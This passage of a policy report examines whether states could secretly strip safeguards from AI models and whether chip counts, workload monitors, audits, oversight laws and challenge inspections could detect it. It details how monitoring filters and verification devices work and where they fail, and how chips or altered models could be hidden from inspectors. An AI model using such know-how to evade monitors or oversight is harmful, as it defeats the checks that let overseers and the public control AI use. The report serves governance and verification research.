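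### Adapting a model to government work

A downloaded model has no access to an army's maps, databases or procedures until someone connects it to them, and governments often hire companies to do that.

The Chinese military publishes many of its requests to suppliers. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* drew on thousands of the military's AI procurement documents from the previous three years. Military units had asked for systems based on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies. In August 2025 one unit asked for a DeepSeek model for tasks that included translation and the analysis of flight paths. Another request was for a DeepSeek model for propaganda and "psychological attack".

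In March 2025, a unit in Anhui Province requested a training ground for cyber operations that would work with DeepSeek and other large models and include "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". A commercial model with safeguards might refuse some of that work, which is a reason to suspect that the unit wanted fewer refusals. The evidence is weak, because defenders also practise against simulated attacks. Like the Pentagon's request for "minimal refusal rates", the tender also doesn't show what the buyer received.

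Tenders can reveal equipment that a treaty would not cover. In a May 2025 tender, a Chinese military laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to use with DeepSeek and Alibaba models. The MIRI draft would require only larger clusters to be declared, yet sixteen H100s would be more than enough for the alteration used as an example.

McFaul and Bresnick say they could not tell from the documents how many American chips the Chinese military was using, and that they learned little about its offensive cyber abilities. The documents also include only what the military chose to publish. If it classified its tenders or gave the work to its own laboratories, outsiders would lose this evidence and would have to learn of the project from someone who worked on it or from intelligence.

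### Running a model for many people

Running a model takes about a third as much computation per token as training it, because the network makes predictions without adjusting its parameters. But a government may run a model every day for years.

If 100,000 officials each used the illustrative model to read and write 100,000 tokens a day, that would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP daily, more than 300 times the computation needed for the alteration. Chips often work less efficiently when they serve users. If they ran at 10% of their top speed, the government would need about 230 H100s, which it could probably fit into an existing data centre without attracting much notice.

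Replacing officials with AI agents would take far more chips. If 100,000 agents each processed 10 million tokens a day, the government would need about 23,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000. Spreading the chips among many smaller sites would make them harder to find.

Finding the chips would not show whether the model running on them refused any requests. It would give other governments a reason to ask, but they would need evidence from inside the site to find out.

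Rented computing is one source of evidence, because the supplier has a contract, payment records and perhaps some knowledge of the work. McFaul and Bresnick found that in July 2024 a Chinese military unit sought 10 million hours of processor time from an outside supplier and required access to certain Nvidia chips. A state with its own data centre has no such supplier, although its builders, electricity company and technicians would still know that the site existed.

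### Using the model

Using a model may have visible effects even if the computers running it are hidden. Scher and Thiergart suggest that outsiders could estimate the capabilities of a country's AI systems from their economic impact, the spread of automation or direct interaction with the systems. They say two important uses, cyber operations and AI research, may be difficult to detect. Both can be done entirely on computers, and an unrestricted model would be valuable for hacking.

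Hackers are much easier to detect when they use someone else's model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a state-linked hacking campaign. The company could examine the hackers' requests because they had passed through its own service.

A company in this position does not need a very accurate monitor. Scher and Thiergart point out that a serious violation would probably take many requests, and inspectors would need to catch only one. If a filter had an independent 1% chance of flagging each forbidden request, the chance of at least one alarm after 300 such requests would be about 95%. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because a filter that misses one kind of request may miss all similar ones. Someone would also have to check the alarms, because a filter that examines millions of harmless requests will flag some by mistake.

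None of this would help if the hackers ran an open-weight model on their own chips. No company would receive the requests, and there would be a foreign filter only if the state had agreed to install it. The victims might still find signs of the attack in their networks and trace it to a government. It would be much harder for them to show which model the attackers had used, or whether it had safeguards, since skilled people can carry out similar attacks with other tools.

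Military and police use can provide clearer evidence because it affects people outside the project. If an AI system selected protesters for arrest or helped carry out an unlawful order, that would show it had not refused. Secrecy laws cannot stop the people affected from noticing what happened to them, although they may not know that AI was involved. This evidence is available even when the state is self-sufficient, but only after the state has begun to use the model against someone.

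## Whether a state's chips can be counted

Most proposals for AI agreements start with chips, which outsiders might find before a state uses its model against anyone. If outsiders knew how many AI chips a state had and where it kept them, they could ask what each group of chips was doing.

### How outsiders count chips

A count of a state's chips starts at the factory. Chipmakers print many copies of a design onto a disc of silicon called a wafer, and some copies are faulty. A factory's output of working chips is the number of wafers, multiplied by the number of chips on each and by the share that work. About 60 chips the size of an H100 fit on a standard wafer, so 10,000 wafers would produce 300,000 working chips if half the chips were good. An outsider who knew the number of wafers, but knew only that between 30% and 70% of the chips worked, could narrow the total only to between 180,000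 and 420,000.

Few companies need watching at this stage. *Introducing Plan A*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, lists Nvidia and Huawei among the few chip designers, and TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China among the few manufacturers.

Sales records can identify the customers of chip makers and server builders, but each resale makes the chips harder to trace. A record may also name a buyer without showing who controls that buyer. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, found it unclear how many chips Chinese firms had bought through subsidiaries abroad (FDD, 2026).

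Without relying on paperwork, outsiders can use a site's power and heat to estimate how many chips it could run. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which cooling equipment must remove. An H100 and its share of the surrounding server draw about 1.3 kilowatts, so a site that supplies 13 megawatts to its computers could run about 10,000 H100s. Outsiders can estimate the power from grid connections or from satellite images, which show cooling towers, backup generators and construction work.

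The last step is to check that the chips are where the records place them, which someone can do by visiting and counting them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes a case in which Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment containing only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, though no court has established this.

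Chips can also answer a coded signal from a computer at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a reply arrives within five milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 kilometres, since the signal has to travel there and back. A missing reply is harder to interpret, because the chip may be hidden, broken or switched off.

### Chips that a state makes for itself

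Several of these steps depend on a foreign supplier, which a self-sufficient state does not have.

| Step | If the state buys chips abroad | If the state designs and makes its own |
|---|---|---|
| Factory output | The foreign maker knows it | The state can keep it secret |
| Sales records | They name at least the first buyer | The state controls any records |
| Power, heat and satellite images | They reveal large sites | They reveal large sites, but outsiders may not know how efficient the chips are |
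| Location checks | The maker can build them in or inspect the site | They need the state's consent |

The first two steps matter most because they supply the total number of chips. Without that total, inspectors can't tell how many chips they have failed to find.

No country is yet fully self-sufficient in chipmaking. China's chip factories still use foreign machinery, and the companies that sell it know roughly how much it can produce. In September 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projected that Huawei would produce about 1/25 as much computing capacity as Nvidia, largely because of American export controls. Huawei is also a commercial company that announces its plans and sells to many customers. An army factory that supplied a single laboratory would give outsiders much less information.

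### Huawei's Horinger site seen from outside

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much outsiders can learn about domestic chips without anyone's permission. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated its capacity in five steps:

1. They obtained commercial satellite images of the site's three zones, which contain nearly identical three-storey buildings. One zone had far fewer cooling towers than the others, so they judged it unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and left it out.
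2. From the type, size and number of cooling units on the four remaining buildings, they estimated that the computers inside could use 286 megawatts.
3. They looked for signs that the buildings were operating. One image appeared to show water vapour above a cooling tower, and another showed coloured smears that meant fans were turning. They concluded that three of the four were running.
4. They used estimates of Huawei's past sales, with a four-month delay between sale and installation, to work out which chips the buildings held. This gave about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.
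5. They converted the chips to a common unit. A 910C performs like about 0.76 of an H100, and the total came to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

The estimate is precise enough to compare countries. Horinger is probably among the largest AI data centres in China, but has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Even at the top of the interval, Horinger's capacity would be far smaller.

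The same result is very imprecise for finding a small project. The top of the interval is almost four times the bottom, a difference of 105,000 H100-equivalents. A few hundred chips more or less would not visibly change the cooling towers.

Satellite images also cannot show which chips a data center holds. If the four buildings held H100s instead of Ascends, the same power could run about 220,000 of them, which would provide roughly twice the computing capacity. Cottier and Bye could avoid confusing the two at Horinger, which nobody was trying to hide, because Huawei publishes information about its products and other researchers track its sales.

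A national count would also have to cover the chips held outside Horinger. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 of its 910C chips, and Horinger accounted for about 11% of them. After a broad search, Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. The rest of the count would therefore involve many smaller sites, which are harder to see and measure.

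### A model of how many chips a state could hide

The most detailed estimate of what a national count would miss comes from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. They first take joint control of the supply of new chips, then trace existing chips and move them to data centres that the other side can inspect. A supplement models covert projects that would try to evade these controls.

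Alexander, who helped write the scenario, reports that the project expects to trace about 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide easily, and customer records would lead inspectors to many of the others.

The model then estimates how much AI computing China could divert if it began a year before the deal. The median is near 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before adjusting for the chance that the chips are later found. That is about 0.75% of the world total, which the scenario puts at about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. The 80% interval runs from 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing at the start of the agreement, or roughly 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

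These figures depend on several assumptions:

- The United States carries out the plan's policies competently.
- China also runs its effort competently, and has only a year's head start.
- Inspectors in the factories stop any large diversion of new chips once the deal begins.
- The United States does not obtain "unambiguous evidence" of a violation. It might still have grounds for suspicion.

The first assumption is generous, since the scenario is written so that the American government makes good decisions. A self-sufficient state could also start much more than a year ahead. If it had secretly set aside part of its factories' output for five years, inspectors arriving at the start of an agreement would have to reconstruct five years of production from the state's own records.

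Inspectors could account for nearly 99% of the world's chips and still miss a substantial part of one country's. Alexander writes that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5% of China's chips under inspection, but the interval of 0.1% to 1.4% refers to the world's computing. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 9% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. If that share held, a project with 1.4% of the world's computing would have the equivalent of about 15% of China's stock.

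The project's members do not treat the numbers as settled. In *Plan A*, a follow-up post on the project's blog, Larsen (2026) wrote that many of the team had different intuitions about covert projects, that substantial uncertainty remained, and that further work could improve the analysis significantly. The authors think someone would very likely discover a covert project of this size eventually, but they are less sure if new tools such as reliable lie detectors do not arrive.

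In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman disputes that the scheme works without trust. Each side would still have to trust the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, and the other side's initial declaration of its computing. The objection is strongest for chips that a state makes itself, because no foreign seller has a record to compare with the declaration.

### What chip smuggling suggests about the model

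No state has yet tried to hide chips from an AI treaty, so the model has not been tested directly. The nearest precedent is the smuggling of American chips into China. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later.

Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

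Epoch AI reached this figure by estimating the same quantity in two ways. The first started with a database of alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then raised it to allow for cases nobody had noticed, which gave a median of about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might handle, which gave about 700,000. Both inputs are very uncertain. For 2024, Epoch AI allowed for between 38 and 150 sellers, each moving between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year.

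Earlier estimates are broadly similar. Grunewald and Fist, at the Center for a New American Security, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. The agreement between these estimates is limited confirmation, because both later estimates borrowed from Grunewald and Fist's work.

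Public allegations account for almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and about nine-tenths of that amount comes from two cases. One involves Megaspeed, and the other involves employees of the server company Supermicro, whom American prosecutors accuse of diverting equipment worth $2.5 billion. The quantity in the Supermicro case is uncertain because the indictment explicitly places only $510 million of the equipment in China. If investigators had missed both cases, the public record would contain only about 30,000 H100-equivalents.

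The share of chip smuggling that is detected is the largest unknown. Epoch AI's estimate ranges from 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%. The median draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

Researchers who trace individual shipments find much smaller quantities. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched government, trade and company records and identified 50 diverted shipments from 2023 to 2025, together worth about $13.4 million. At $30,000 a chip, that would be about 450 H100s, less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's median estimate. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

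These investigations mostly came too late to stop anyone from using the chips. C4ADS published its findings in September 2026, at least eight months after the shipments. Epoch AI says that detection is easier than interception. Catching a smuggler once may reveal years of earlier sales, which improves the count even though it doesn't recover the chips.

Smuggling makes the model's interval look somewhat optimistic. Commercial smugglers obtained about 3% of the world's AI computing despite US efforts to enforce export controls, which is twice the top of the model's 80% interval for a planned state effort. The comparison is imperfect, since the smugglers had more than a year and the treaty would bring much stricter controls. Their task was also easier, because they only had to get chips into China, where selling them is legal, while a covert project would also have to hide them from inspectors.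 Many smuggled chips may be in ordinary data centres that an inspector could visit.

Epoch AI's smuggling estimate does not count chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries, which American rules generally permit, or chips that a state takes from its own factories.

### Devices that check what declared chips are doing

Once inspectors find a group of chips, they need to know what work the chips are doing. Several groups made progress on this task, called workload verification, in 2026, though their devices are still only used in experiments and pilots.

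One approach is to measure the electric current flowing to each AI chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this with a coil that senses the current. Kimpson used 23.4 hours of recordings and fitted a statistical model only to permitted activity, meaning idle time and inference (running a finished model), so that anything unfamiliar raised an alarm. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including training under five kinds of disguise. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, with a median delay of three seconds.

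That is fast enough to detect the removal of safeguards while it is happening, but only on a chip that the state has agreed not to use for any training. If the agreement allowed some fine-tuning, inspectors could not tell from the current alone whether a run was removing safeguards or teaching the model to translate.

Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work. At that rate, separate monitors on 10,000 chips would send inspectors about 27,000 false alarms a day. The monitor also needs an honest recording of permitted work to learn from. When Kimpson tested it with a corrupted recording, it could miss hidden training without any sign of a fault.

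Another approach uses network taps and reruns some of the declared work, as in Baker and colleagues' scheme. Amodo, the engineering company behind *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, is building a pilot of this kind for a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips, whereas Horinger holds more than 100,000 chips.

Cryptography may eventually remove the need to rerun anything. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system in which a company or government commits to a particular model and then supplies a mathematical proof that each answer came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify rules on the pace of AI development. Like the hashes that Scher and Thiergart describe, the proofs could not reveal an altered copy kept elsewhere.

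Developers of these tools increasingly focus on inference. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, explains that it is probably easier to show that chips are running only permitted models than to show that training has stayed within agreed limits. But an agreement based on the easier check might have to ban all training on the monitored chips, and Lui warns against relying on this approach alone. Its advantage for detecting unrestricted models is that it checks which model is running, not just how much computation has taken place.

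The equipment would be cheap compared with the data centres. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that the equipment would add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Kokotajlo also argues that about 99% of AI computing is in large data centres that states could declare.

Estimates of when the tools will be ready are less firm. In July 2026 Alexander expected the technology to take one or two years. In December David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, judged in the review *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that the tools were not ready to deploy. If a treaty to pause training took effect now, it would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen under supervision.

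All of these tools can make it risky to break the rules at a declared data centre, but they give no information about chips that inspectors have not found.

### What a count can limit

Counting chips is most useful for limiting a rival's attempt to build the world's most advanced AI. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, about half of the 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research. A covert project with 1.5 million would have about 1.5% as much computing power as the open projects combined, so the AI Futures Project expects it to need many years to gain a decisive advantage. An error of a few hundred thousand chips would not change that conclusion much.

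This benefit may shrink over time. Alexander accepts that such a deal would become impossible once a university laboratory's equipment could train dangerous AI, because anyone might be hiding a few suitable computers. Baker and colleagues add that checks designed for large clusters would be less reliable if developers could train models on widely scattered chips.

For an unrestricted model, the hidden remainder is already much too large. Even the bottom of the model's interval, about 200,000 H100-equivalents, would be enough for each of the jobs in the earlier illustrations:

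| Job | H100s needed | What 200,000 hidden H100-equivalents could do |
|---|---|---|
| Remove safeguards from a finished model | 16 for about 16 minutes | Supply the chips 12,500 times over |
| Run the model for 100,000 officials | 230 | Supply the chips about 870 times over |
| Run 100,000 busy AI agents | 23,000 | Supply the chips more than eight times over |
| Train a frontier model from scratch | 100,000 for 90 days | Finish in about 45 days |

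With the median of 1.5 million, the state could complete that frontier training run in about six days.

Removing a model's safeguards would take 16 chips. To be sure that a state did not have that many uncounted, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.99999% of the 200 million chips in the scenario. C4ADS found 56 chips, more than three times as many as needed, in the purchasing records of Chinese universities and research institutes.

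## Whether auditors and inspectors can reach state laboratories

Counting chips cannot rule out a job that needs only sixteen of them. An auditor might still find evidence of the job in the laboratory's records, if those records are complete enough and the auditor has the right to see them.

### What an audit can find

An auditor with full access could check computing logs for the jobs that ran, the chips they used and when they ran, and access records for the accounts that opened or copied a model's weights. The auditor could also send requests to the model and see which it refuses. A few dozen requests that commercial models normally refuse would be enough to expose an unrestricted model.

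Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe what the computing logs should contain. They want to slow AI development by getting companies to use less of their computing to make AI more capable, and the logs would show whether a company had done so. A company would record every job in a database. The entry for a research job would list its owner, code, data, chip type and running time. The entry for a use of a finished model would list the model, the user's account and the number of tokens. About every two weeks, the company would publish the share of computing that went to each purpose, and an outside auditor would check the figures.

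The log would normally include a transcript of each exchange, except where a customer's contract forbids the company to retain data, as government contracts often do. An auditor might therefore see that an intelligence agency had used a billion tokens in two weeks but be unable to read any of its requests.

Dean and Larsen consider this basic version too weak if companies have a strong motive to cheat. They think that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even then. In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) say that they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail". An error of six percentage points would still be tolerable for their purpose, because it would not hide the change in their example, in which a company cuts the share of computing it uses for more capable AI from 66% to 20%.

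The same error could easily hide the removal of safeguards. If the 6% is a share of all the company's computing, it equals 60,000 chips at a company with a million H100-equivalents. Over two weeks, those chips could provide about 20 million chip-hours. The alteration in the earlier illustration took about four chip-hours, so the company could repeat it nearly five million times within the margin of error.

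Random checks would add little. Dean and Larsen suggest that each disclosure describe about 30 projects outside capabilities research, selected at random but with larger projects more likely to be picked. In their example, this other research takes 4% of the company's computing, or about 13 million chip-hours in two weeks for a company of this size. Even if staff honestly recorded the alteration as a separate project in this category, it would have roughly a 1 in 100,000 chance of being selected.

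An auditor could do much better by searching the log for every training job that started from a finished model, since each entry would include the job's code and data. The 6% figure describes how well auditors could account for computing, and an audit designed to find changes to a model's weights might be far more sensitive. But such an audit would still need a complete log. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a developer could get around almost any restriction on the resources used for AI research by doing the forbidden work on computers that nobody effectively monitors.

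Dean and Larsen also worry that executives might deceive the auditor. They want companies to publish the figures in documents where false statements carry legal penalties, such as financial reports. That remedy is much weaker for a state laboratory, where the people who keep the log, approve the work and appoint the auditor may all answer to the same minister.

### Whom the AI laws bind

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. But auditors also need a legal right to enter, and the main AI laws give no one the right to enter a secret military laboratory.

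The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 2 extends this exclusion to any type of organisation, so it covers a private contractor as well as an army laboratory. According to the Act's introductory text, a military system does come under the Act if someone also uses it, even temporarily, for another purpose such as ordinary law enforcement, but a regulator would first have to learn about that use.

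The Council of Europe's AI convention, also from 2024, is the first binding international treaty on AI. Article 3 excludes national defence from the convention. It also lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law. Each government chooses its own oversight bodies and reports to a conference of the parties, and the convention has no international inspectors.

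In the United States, three states regulate the largest AI developers:

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. It has stricter rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Developers above the same revenue level will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).
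- Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to do so.

Legislators wrote these laws for companies. A defence ministry has a budget instead of revenue, and American states generally cannot regulate the federal government's operations without the consent of Congress. California's computing threshold is also about 17 million times the computing used in the illustrative alteration, so an organisation that only altered someone else's model would fall far below it.

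The state laws could still apply to some government work through suppliers. An auditor in Illinois might learn that a company had supplied a less restricted version of its model, but would probably need a security clearance to examine one built for classified work. SB 53 lets companies remove information from their published safety documents to protect national security.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, so a secret laboratory would not need a national security exemption.

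### Who can look into classified work

Bodies that oversee secret programmes may be able to examine work that AI laws exclude. In the United States, these are Congress, the courts and the inspectors general, who monitor government departments from within.

American law requires the president to keep the congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. For the most sensitive covert operations, the president can limit notice to the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of the two committees, eight people in all. The defence department's special access programmes are kept more secret than ordinary classified work. The department must notify the congressional defence committees 30 days before it starts one, but the defence secretary can restrict sensitive details to each committee's chair and senior minority member.

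These legislators may learn that an AI programme exists without learning whether its model refuses any requests. To find out, they would need security-cleared experts to test the model. The 30-day rule applies to new programmes, but a laboratory could alter a model within an existing programme in less than an hour.

Legislators can also learn about a programme too late. The CIA began its secret interrogation programme in 2002 but did not brief most members of the Senate intelligence committee until September 2006, on the day the president publicly acknowledged it. A few senior members had known about it for years but could not discuss it openly.

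Courts can order the government to produce documents, but someone must first bring a case. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was certain to intercept their communications. Someone whom a secret AI model had selected for surveillance might face the same difficulty. Even if the case went ahead, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence if disclosing it would endanger national security.

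Inspectors general are the closest thing to real auditors of a state laboratory. They have cleared staff and can examine classified work without waiting for a lawsuit. But the defence secretary can stop the department's inspector general from investigating sensitive intelligence or operational matters, although both officials must report this to Congress. The president can also remove inspectors general, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17, including the defence department's.

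China has fewer independent observers. The Communist Party controls the legislature, courts and press, and its Central Military Commission commands the armed forces. The military's own auditors and discipline inspectors can be powerful. In June 2024 the party expelled two former defence ministers for corruption after investigations by the military's inspectors. But these inspectors serve the party leadership, so while they might expose an unrestricted model that a unit built without permission, they have no reason to expose one that the leadership ordered.

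The American system gives more people a chance to discover such a project, including members of a rival party. They could challenge the government in private or cut the project's funding, but what they learned would usually remain classified, so foreign governments would still have no proof to examine for themselves.

### When a government need not hide

A government that believes it has a right to an unrestricted model may see no need to build it in secret. In 2026 the American defence department argued openly that a supplier should not limit the department's lawful uses of AI.

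The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began in autumn 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can't ban Anthropic's AI models* (2026). The Pentagon wanted Claude on its GenAI.mil platform without the company's bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop the bans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which cites the court's opinion. Anthropic refused.

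The department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, cancelled its contracts with the company, and ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Other suppliers can see how much a similar refusal might cost them.

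The courts have disagreed about the two designations. In September, an appeals court upheld one of them by two votes to one, and the majority said the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it performing authorised national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On this reasoning, a department may treat the possibility of built-in refusals as a security risk.

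On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026) thought the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

The America First Policy Institute, founded by former Trump officials, supported the government in court. It argues that officials accountable to the public should decide how to conduct a war, and that a company should not have a "private veto over lawful operations". This is a serious argument, since nobody elected Anthropic's executives. But secrecy weakens it, because the public cannot hold officials accountable for uses of AI it doesn't know about.

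The dispute concerned usage terms rather than safeguards, but by August both sides agreed that Anthropic had no access to its models once the government had deployed them in national security systems. Without access, a supplier cannot check whether anyone has altered its model.

The government has also kept some of its own rules secret. It issued an executive order on advanced AI in June 2026, and by mid-October it had a framework for frontier models but had not published it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the framework a de facto licensing system and says it is unclear which models it covers, who may read it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a foreign institute could not test those models even if their developers were willing. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that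 the White House and AI companies were working on secret safety measures, while lawmakers criticised the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc".

An outsider who found a less restricted American model could not tell whether it broke the rules of an unpublished framework. The government might say that it had approved the model.

### What a challenge inspection could reach

Other governments are less likely to accept that answer, but they need permission to enter. Many arms control treaties provide for routine visits to declared sites. In a challenge inspection, by contrast, another government demands access to a site where it suspects a violation.

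MIRI's draft treaty on superintelligence includes challenge inspections modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The two systems differ in ways that matter for a powerful state:

| | MIRI draft | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Every member of the Executive Council must agree | The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours |
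| The accused state's vote | It can block the inspection if it sits on the council | It has no vote on the request |
| Access | Within 24 hours of the council's decision | Within 108 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country |
| Annual limit | 20 inspections in each country | No fixed number |

The MIRI draft's council begins with two members, the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own laboratories. The inspected state and the state that requested the visit must also both approve the inspectors. Smaller countries would have less protection from inspection, because they would have no seat on the council unless the founders admitted them.

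A veto would make other governments more suspicious, and the draft lets each state continue to gather intelligence independently. Scher and colleagues' dispute procedures also require the accused state to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The council can call for sanctions if it finds a violation, but that decision also needs a consensus, so either founder could block a finding against itself.

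The access rules are better suited to finding chips than model weights. Once the council has called for an inspection, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. They would probably notice an attempt to remove thousands of chips, but staff could delete a model in minutes, and the remaining chips would have many innocent uses.

The annual limit also makes inspections depend on good information. Suppose a country had 2,000 buildings with at least sixteen AI chips each, and one of them contained an unrestricted model. Twenty random inspections would have a 1% chance of including the right building. If intelligence agencies narrowed the search to 40 buildings, the chance would rise to 50%. Inspectors who reached the right building would still have to find the model.

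Auditors and inspectors might not have the authority to look for an unrestricted model. The MIRI draft permits challenge inspections when there is credible information about "dangerous AI activities", which it defines as activities that substantially increase the risk of superintelligence. Removing a model's safeguards would probably not qualify, and governments have not agreed on a separate rule against it.

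### Why access that reassures also exposes secrets

A state that obeys the rules may still refuse inspections. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explained that the access a rival needs to check a state's weapons programme may also reveal weaknesses the rival could exploit in a war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access would reassure the rival and still keep the inspected state secure. They found that this trade-off had undermined arms control in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers during the Cold War.

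The fear of espionage has some basis. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the forces that protected Saddam Hussein.

In the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, the United States asked for seven on-site inspections a year, while the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three (Daley, *Proving the Negative*, 2026). Instruments could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. Inspectors would therefore have needed to visit some of the places where the ground had shaken, and they might have seen military secrets on the way.

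Neither number came from a technical calculation, and Daley describes each as a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. If there were 100 suspicious tremors in a year and inspectors chose among them at random, three visits would give a 3% chance of reaching any particular one, and seven would give 7%. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspections.

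Governments might agree to an AI treaty that limits very large training runs, which are easier to verify from outside, but omits small changes to existing models.

Daley applies the trade-off to a possible agreement under which the United States and China would declare training runs above a certain size. Laboratories and data centres would keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A joint office would compare these with chip inventories and ask for access when something looked wrong. Daley expects attempts to solve one problem to make others worse:

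- More detailed records would give inspectors more assurance, but could reveal strategic secrets.
- Restrictions on what inspectors may see would protect those secrets, but leave more room for doubt.
- Better AI tools would help inspectors find violations, and would also help them infer secrets from the same records.
- Domestic opponents of the agreement could use any remaining doubt to demand still more access.

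A log of chip use could show that a military laboratory had doubled its work just before a crisis, even if it gave no details of the work. Daley assumes that both countries want advance warning of each other's progress. A country that expected a lasting advantage from its lead would have little reason to give it.

Inspecting a state laboratory for an unrestricted model could expose more secrets than checking the size of a training run. Inspectors can check size mostly from totals, such as the number of chips and how long they ran. To learn whether a model refuses requests, they must test it or study how its developers trained it. Either method could reveal what a military model can do and what its owner wants it for.

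### Whether managed access could solve the problem

Supporters of verification reply that inspectors need not see everything. Under managed access, the inspected state may protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, lets it cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and log off computers. This can work at a chemical plant, because inspectors can still take samples and test them for banned substances. In an AI laboratory, the evidence is on the computers, so logging them off could hide what inspectors came to find.

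Inspectors would need a way to test a model without seeing its weights, and confidential computation could provide one. Both governments would first inspect a testing program and the computer on which it would run. The host would then load the model, and the program would send it harmful requests that the host had not seen in advance. Only an agreed result would leave the computer, such as the percentage of requests the model had refused.

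Shih and colleagues, a group of American, Chinese and European researchers, describe proof-based verification as one of three complementary approaches, alongside methods based on oversight and on infrastructure. The MIRI draft has a simpler protection for large training runs, which lets inspectors read the code and data at the site but not take away any data or storage devices.

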